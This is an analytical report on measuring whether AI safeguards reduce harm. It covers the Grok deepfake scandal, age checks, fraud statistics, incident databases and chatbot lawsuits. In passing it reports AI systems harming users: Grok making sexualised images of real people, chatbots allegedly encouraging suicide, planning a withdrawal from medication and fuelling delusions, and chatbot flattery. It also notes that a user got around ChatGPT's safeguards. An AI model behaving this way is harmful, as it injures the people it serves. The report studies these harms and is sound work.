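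The 53% and 3% figures are not directly comparable because they use different definitions. AI Forensics counted anyone in minimal attire, including people who had been photographed that way or whom Grok had invented, while Fontana and colleagues counted only images that a user had explicitly asked Grok to sexualise. But the change of definition is unlikely to account for the whole difference, and the number of images had also fallen. If Grok was still posting about 35,000 images a day, as it was just before the craze, then 3% would be roughly 1,000 a day, compared with about 200,000 a day at the peak by the lower of the two nine-day estimates. The restrictions and the end of the craze together probably removed the great majority of these images from X, but enough remained to be a serious problem.

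Of the 839 users who made the remaining images, the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases. X might have prevented several hundred images in the sample by suspending those nine accounts, though their owners could have opened new ones. Filtering the requests would have been harder, because users often asked for small changes to an outfit or pose that can look innocent unless the filter also checks the photograph and the earlier edits.

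The study also shows the rare-event problem in practice. A human reviewer rejected 1,117 (42%) of the 2,643 conversations an AI model had flagged, even though the model had wrongly flagged only about 2% of the harmless conversations. Missed cases are harder to count. In a check of 200 conversations, the model seems to have missed about one case among the 100 it hadn't flagged. If it missed 1% of the other 47,000 or so unflagged conversations, the true share of sexualised edits would be about 4% instead of 3%.

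### What regulators and courts found

EU law had required X to assess the risks of its service long before the scandal. X published three annual reports under this duty but did not assess Grok in any of them, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. X complied with the form of the requirement but left out the feature that later caused the harm. It acted in January only after a public outcry, by which time governments were opening investigations and blocking Grok.

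Several authorities have since examined whether the new safeguards work. On March 26, an Amsterdam court found reasonable doubt about xAI's claim that it had made such images impossible to generate, Tech Policy Press reports. The court ordered Grok to stop undressing Dutch residents without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. A safeguard could have prevented most of the harm and still failed the court's test, because making such images impossible to generate is much harder than making them less common.

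In June, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that Grok's image tool had launched without proper safeguards and that X and xAI had broken privacy law. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reported that the violation was continuing despite the new measures and that xAI had accepted only some of the recommendations. The same month, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's platform.

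Other cases are unresolved. The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26 and hadn't announced a decision by early December. Virginia and Oregon sued in November, and Virginia alleges that X's statements about its January safeguards were false or misleading, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). The company says it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, and it has sued users it accuses of making sexualised images.

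### Age limits, age prediction and parental controls

There is much less public data on age-based safeguards because the conversations they affect are private. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, after limiting those chats to two hours a day. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. It later added age prediction, which uses account activity to estimate whether the owner is a minor and applies stricter settings if so.

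In its February 2026 update, OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" with the parental controls. It didn't say how many families had linked their accounts, how often parents received a warning or how many of the warnings were justified. Even a high number of linked accounts would show only that the safeguard reached people, and the families who sign up may be those already paying attention.

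Age prediction will mistake some minors for adults and some adults for minors. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users are minors and the system is right 90% of the time for both groups. Among 1,000 users, it would restrict 90 of the 100 minors and treat the other 10 as adults. It would also restrict 90 of the 900 adults, so half of the restricted accounts would belong to adults. Those adults would have to prove their age or accept the limits, which gives the company a commercial reason to make the system more lenient, and it would then miss more minors.

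An age check can also fail for technical reasons that outsiders rarely see. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), by Britain's media regulator Ofcom, says that pornography behind X's age gate remained visible, under certain conditions, to accounts that hadn't verified their age. Ofcom had used its legal powers to obtain information from X, and X fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom raised it. The fault wasn't directly related to Grok, which was the reason for the investigation.

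Teenagers have simpler workarounds, such as opening a second account, borrowing an adult's, or using a chatbot without signing in where that's possible. Those shut out of Character.AI could also switch to another product, since most of the chatbots that paediatricians audited in 2025 had no process for verifying age.

Whether a restriction helps depends on what users do instead. Suppose 20 of every 100,000 teenagers on an app come to serious harm each year from using it. The app bans them, and half give up chatbots while the other half move to a product where the risk is 30 in 100,000. The overall rate falls from 20 to 15. If the risk on the new product were 50, it would rise to 25. When half the users switch, the ban increases harm if the new product is more than twice as dangerous as the original. Character.AI can see from its logs that former users have left, but not what they did next.

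### What it takes to credit the safeguard

A before-and-after comparison is most convincing if researchers use the same definition and the same grader throughout, and know the trend before the change. They also need a comparison group that the safeguard didn't affect, because the numbers can also change when a craze fades, a school term starts or a company changes several things at once. And they have to check whether harm has moved elsewhere, preferably by measuring the harm itself.

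| Case | Same measure before and after | Comparison group | Looked for harm that moved | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, October 2025 | Apparently | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT, May 2026 | Yes, in tests | Yes, in tests | No | No |
| Grok on X | Yes until mid-January, then no | Partly | Partly | Closely |
| ChatGPT's parental controls | No figures | No | No | No |

None of the cases meets the whole standard, but the October comparison is decent evidence that ChatGPT's replies improved by OpenAI's definition. A model writes its replies directly, so a change in them has fewer possible explanations than a change in users' lives. A sudden shift in what users talked about could have contributed, but only a very large shift would produce a 65% fall within weeks.

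The Grok episode comes closest to showing that a safeguard reduced harm. A sexualised picture of a real woman, posted under her own photograph, harms her whether or not anything else follows, so a count of such pictures is nearly a count of harm. The unrestricted app is a rough comparison group, but nobody counted its images before and after the change. This matters because blocked users were most likely to go there. Images made in the app stay private unless someone shares them, so part of the improvement on X may be abuse that outsiders can no longer see. Victims would still benefit somewhat, since fewer strangers would see the pictures.

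The EU's ban on AI tools for making fake nudes, which took effect in early December 2026, could allow a better test. Researchers could compare visits to these tools from EU countries and from similar countries without a ban, starting with records from before December, and check whether traffic moved to services that ignore European law. The precedent isn't promising, since a study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, cited by Fontana and colleagues, found that a new US regulation did not suppress activity on three forums where people make sexual deepfakes.

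## Incident reports, court cases and loss statistics

Grok's pictures on X were public, but most other harms from AI happen in private and become known only if a victim complains, a journalist writes about the case or a family goes to court. These records describe real losses, injuries and deaths, which the tests and audits leave out. But they include only cases that someone reported, so they are much better evidence that a harm occurs than of how often it occurs or whether a safeguard has made it rarer.

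### Fraud losses and the first count of AI complaints

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) also includes the FBI's first count of complaints related to AI. These 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total) involved reported losses of $893 million (4.3%). Their average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

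The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) keeps a separate database. According to its testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), consumers submitted 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and reported losing $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and just over $12 billion the year before. The FTC (2026) also announced that scams in which the criminal poses as a bank, an official or someone else the victim trusts accounted for $3.5 billion of the reported losses, nearly three times as much as in 2020. The FBI passes complaints to the FTC's database, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

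The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI at all, which can make the count too high or too low. A fraudster who sells shares in imaginary AI trading software may use no AI, but the victim's complaint will probably mention AI. This could matter a lot, because investment scams make up $632 million of the $893 million. But victims who don't suspect that AI wrote the messages they received won't mention it. The FBI points out that investment scams of all kinds cost more than $8 billion, and takes the gap as evidence that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That may be right, but the gap would also exist if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

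For scams that imitate a relative in distress, often with a cloned voice, victims who mentioned AI reported losses of just over $5 million.

### Why rising losses don't prove that safeguards fail

Suppose AI makes scams so cheap that criminals attempt twice as many, and safeguards stop 30% of them. Losses would rise by 40% (2 × 0.7 = 1.4) instead of doubling, but published statistics would show only the 40% increase. Loss statistics also reflect many things besides AI. The FTC says the increase in losses since 2020 comes largely from more people reporting that they lost $100,000 or more, and about half of the 2025 total comes from investment scams.

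Changes in reporting can also look like changes in crime. A study cited by the FTC found that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private group that handles consumer complaints. If that share rose to 6%, complaints would go up by 25% even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

Estimates of the true cost are therefore uncertain. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) put the cost of fraud in 2024 at up to $195.9 billion, about 16 times what people reported. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) scales up the FBI's figures, and its growth rate implies about $118 billion for 2024. It puts the cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, roughly seven times the FBI's $893 million. The ratio is the same for online crime as a whole,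 so the estimate seems to be based on the assumption that victims of AI scams report them as often as other victims do.

A successful transparency measure could increase the FBI's count of complaints that mention AI, because better AI labels and detection tools would help more victims learn that the person in the video was fake. The FBI didn't count these complaints before 2025, so it has no earlier figure for comparison.

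Falling losses are hard to interpret for the same reasons. *Consumer Protection* (2026), by Seto Bagdoyan of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, where government, police and industry share data and disrupt scams. The Australian government credits the centre with a 13.1% fall in reported losses from 2022 to 2023. This is encouraging, but it compares only two years, without a group the centre didn't affect, and the fall can't be credited to AI labels or model testing.

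### How incident databases collect their cases

Researchers who want to study a wider range of harms often turn to two public collections. A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a case to it, and most submissions are links to news articles. Editors decide whether an event qualifies and group all reports about it under one number. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automates this work. Its software scans news worldwide, picks out articles about AI harms and hazards, and groups those that seem to describe the same event. The database can miss an event that nobody submits, while the monitor can misread an article or count one event twice.

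Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. AI use was also growing quickly, so this doesn't mean that AI became 56% more dangerous. ChatGPT, for example, went from about 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to more than 900 million in February 2026. If the risk per user stayed the same, that growth would produce 80% more incidents. If a safeguard cut the risk per user by 30%, incidents would still rise by 26%.

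Press attention distorts the counts too. The first lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide made international news, and it probably led reporters to look for similar cases. Voice-cloning scams are now so common that a new one may not be reported even locally. The databases are therefore likely to miss the largest share of cases for the most common harms. Official scrutiny also affects the counts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed more incidents involving AI agents after California's attorney general announced an investigation, but this doesn't show that such incidents had become more frequent.

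Complaints to the government don't show how often AI products harm consumers. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reports that the FTC's database contained about 200 complaints against major AI companies, some of them about poor service. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* describes complaints from ChatGPT users about their mental health, when the product had about 700 million weekly users. Dividing 200 by 700 million gives less than one complaint per three million users, which is meaningless as a rate of harm because few people who are harmed write to the FTC and most ChatGPT users don't live in the United States.

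These collections are more useful for discovering new kinds of harm. A developer can sometimes learn what to test for from a single well-documented case.

### What the lawsuits have established

The best-known case against a companion chatbot is Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into a harmful relationship and lacked adequate protection for children. Google said it had no part in designing or running the product. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The judge did not find that the chatbot caused the death, because at that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would justify a lawsuit. The parties settled in January 2026 without announcing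 any payment, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*.

Mills (2026) reports in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that companion platforms had settled five wrongful-death cases by August 2026. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing, and in either case the public gets no finding about the safeguards.

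Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death, and the two sides give very different accounts of his conversations with ChatGPT. The parents allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. OpenAI denies causing his death and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk long before he used it, and that he got around its safeguards.

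Both sets of facts could be true. If so, the detector flagged the danger but nobody acted on it, and the repeated referrals did not lead him to help. A count of referrals, like the one California will require from 2027, would still make this case look like more than 100 successes.

In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That supports the general concern about them, but it isn't an admission that this weakness caused Adam's death.

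More recent suits cover a wider range of harms. In June, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, 2026; The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits. The same month, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, alleged that ChatGPT had planned her withdrawal from the medicine that controlled her seizures. They accuse it of effectively practising medicine without a licence (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). No court has tested whether the withdrawal contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). A California man with bipolar disorder is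 suing on his own behalf, alleging that ChatGPT fuelled his delusion and self-harm, which he survived (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character.AI and Google | Companion chatbot unsafe for a child | Settled, no finding |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Hundreds of flagged messages, no intervention | OpenAI denies causing the death; no known verdict |
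| Canadian mother v. OpenAI | ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide | No known verdict |
| Three suits from October | Negligence led to a 15-year-old's death and to mental health harms | Recently filed |
| Wan's parents v. OpenAI | ChatGPT planned withdrawal from a vital medicine | Recently filed, causation untested |
| Man with bipolar disorder v. OpenAI | Lack of safeguards deepened his delusions | No known verdict |

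No court appears to have found after a trial that a chatbot caused a user's death. Regulators' findings have been about safeguards. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million, partly over inadequate age checks, and didn't have to show that a particular child had come to harm.

Claims against Character.AI may have become harder to pursue. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a post on his blog about chatbot failures, Brinsa writes that the company is in bankruptcy. In the United States, bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, and people with claims may have to share whatever money is left.

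### What court documents can reveal

A developer decides what goes into its system card, but in a lawsuit a court can force it to hand over documents it would rather keep private. These may include complete chat logs, records of which messages its monitoring flagged, unpublished test results and staff warnings from before a launch. FTC commissioner Meador (2025) observed in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* that Adam Raine left no note, but did leave a long series of conversations with ChatGPT. Such logs are especially valuable because they can show whether a referral came before or after a harmful reply and how the user responded, which an audit with simulated users can only imitate.

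Court documents have their own biases. In the complaint and the answer, each side quotes the passages that best support its case. Judges can keep sensitive documents sealed, and a settlement usually prevents the evidence from coming out at trial. The cases are also highly selected, because families sue over deaths but have no reason to sue when a chatbot helps someone, for example by persuading them to call a friend.

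### How many young people are exposed

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of these, 19.2% had used a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, equivalent to about 8.2 million people nationally. About 43% of these users sought such advice at least monthly. In a similar survey a year earlier, 13.1% of respondents had used a chatbot this way, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026).

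The share of young people using chatbots this way rose by 47% in a year, so even if safeguards had cut the risk per user by 25%, the number harmed would have risen by about 10%.

Of those who had sought advice from a chatbot, 63%, or about 5.2 million people, had told nobody. If one of them is injured or dies, parents and doctors may not think to check the chatbot, and the case may never reach a database or a court. Nearly 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but RAND cautions that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users more than the quality of the advice.

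The survey also helps explain why a single death can't settle whether chatbots cause suicides. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people of this age die by suicide each year, which is close to the recent American rate. Among 8.2 million users, there would be about 820 suicides a year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of those young people would have talked to a chatbot about suicide. If chatbots raised the risk by 10%, there would be about 82 more deaths, and if they lowered it by 10%, about 82 fewer. A chat log from one death is consistent with all three possibilities.

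A court can still reach a reasonable decision about whether a chatbot was more likely than not a cause of a particular death. A log in which the chatbot discourages a teenager from confiding in his parents is relevant evidence. But the verdict would only settle responsibility for that death, not establish the overall effect of chatbots.

Comparing users with non-users wouldn't solve the problem either. Young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health had 1.89 times the odds of using chatbots for advice, after adjustment for factors such as age and sex. Users would therefore probably have more crises than non-users even if every chatbot were harmless.

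### What a true harm rate would require

To measure a safeguard's effect, researchers need to compare the harm rates of otherwise similar users with and without it. The harm rate is the number of people harmed divided by the number of users over a given period.

Researchers would need to follow about 15 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in suicides, from 10 to 9 per 100,000, at the usual 5% significance level. Each group would be larger than the total number of young Americans in the RAND estimate. A study that counted hospital visits for self-harm could be considerably smaller, because those visits are much more common than suicides.

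Researchers could follow that many people through existing records, but not with a questionnaire. A company could give a safeguard to a random half of the adult users who had agreed to take part, then send a health agency a list of who was in each group. The agency would match the list to hospital and death records and return only the totals for each group. It wouldn't need to see any conversations, and the company wouldn't learn who had been in hospital. To study fraud, a platform could randomise a scam warning in the same way, and banks could report the losses.

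Brinsa reports that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes Character.AI's app and its users' chat histories. Data that people gave to one company can end up with another, so users would have good reason to hesitate before agreeing to share it.

Governments now collect some of the necessary data, but in separate places and for other purposes.

| Data needed | Who collects something similar | What is missing |
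|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Companies; surveys such as RAND's | Users by age, amount of use and active safeguards |
| Standard incident reports | FBI; California under SB 53; the EU under its voluntary code | A common form that names the product and says whether the safeguard appeared |
| Access for researchers | FTC, for its own study of seven companies | Access for independent researchers |
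| Links to health or fraud records | No known programme for chatbots | Everything |

SB 53's incident reports cover only catastrophes, and the EU's code binds only the companies that sign it. SB 243's referral counts won't show what happened to the users who were referred.

A common standard for fraud seems a long way off. Federal agencies have no shared definition of a scam, and the FBI's complaint form has no field where victims can say they were scammed. Bagdoyan's office recommended a shared definition and a single national estimate in April 2025. The FBI disagreed with both recommendations and later raised concerns about the agencies' different legal powers.

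The FTC is best placed to learn more about chatbots because it can compel companies to provide internal figures that no outside researcher can get. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies to provide information for a study, including how they monitor and enforce their own rules and age limits. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said lawmakers needed evidence from the study because the debate revolved around anecdotes and high-profile incidents (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). The findings were still pending in June 2026. In October, the agency also sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). To find out how many users came to harm, the FTC would still have to match the companies' figures with medical records.
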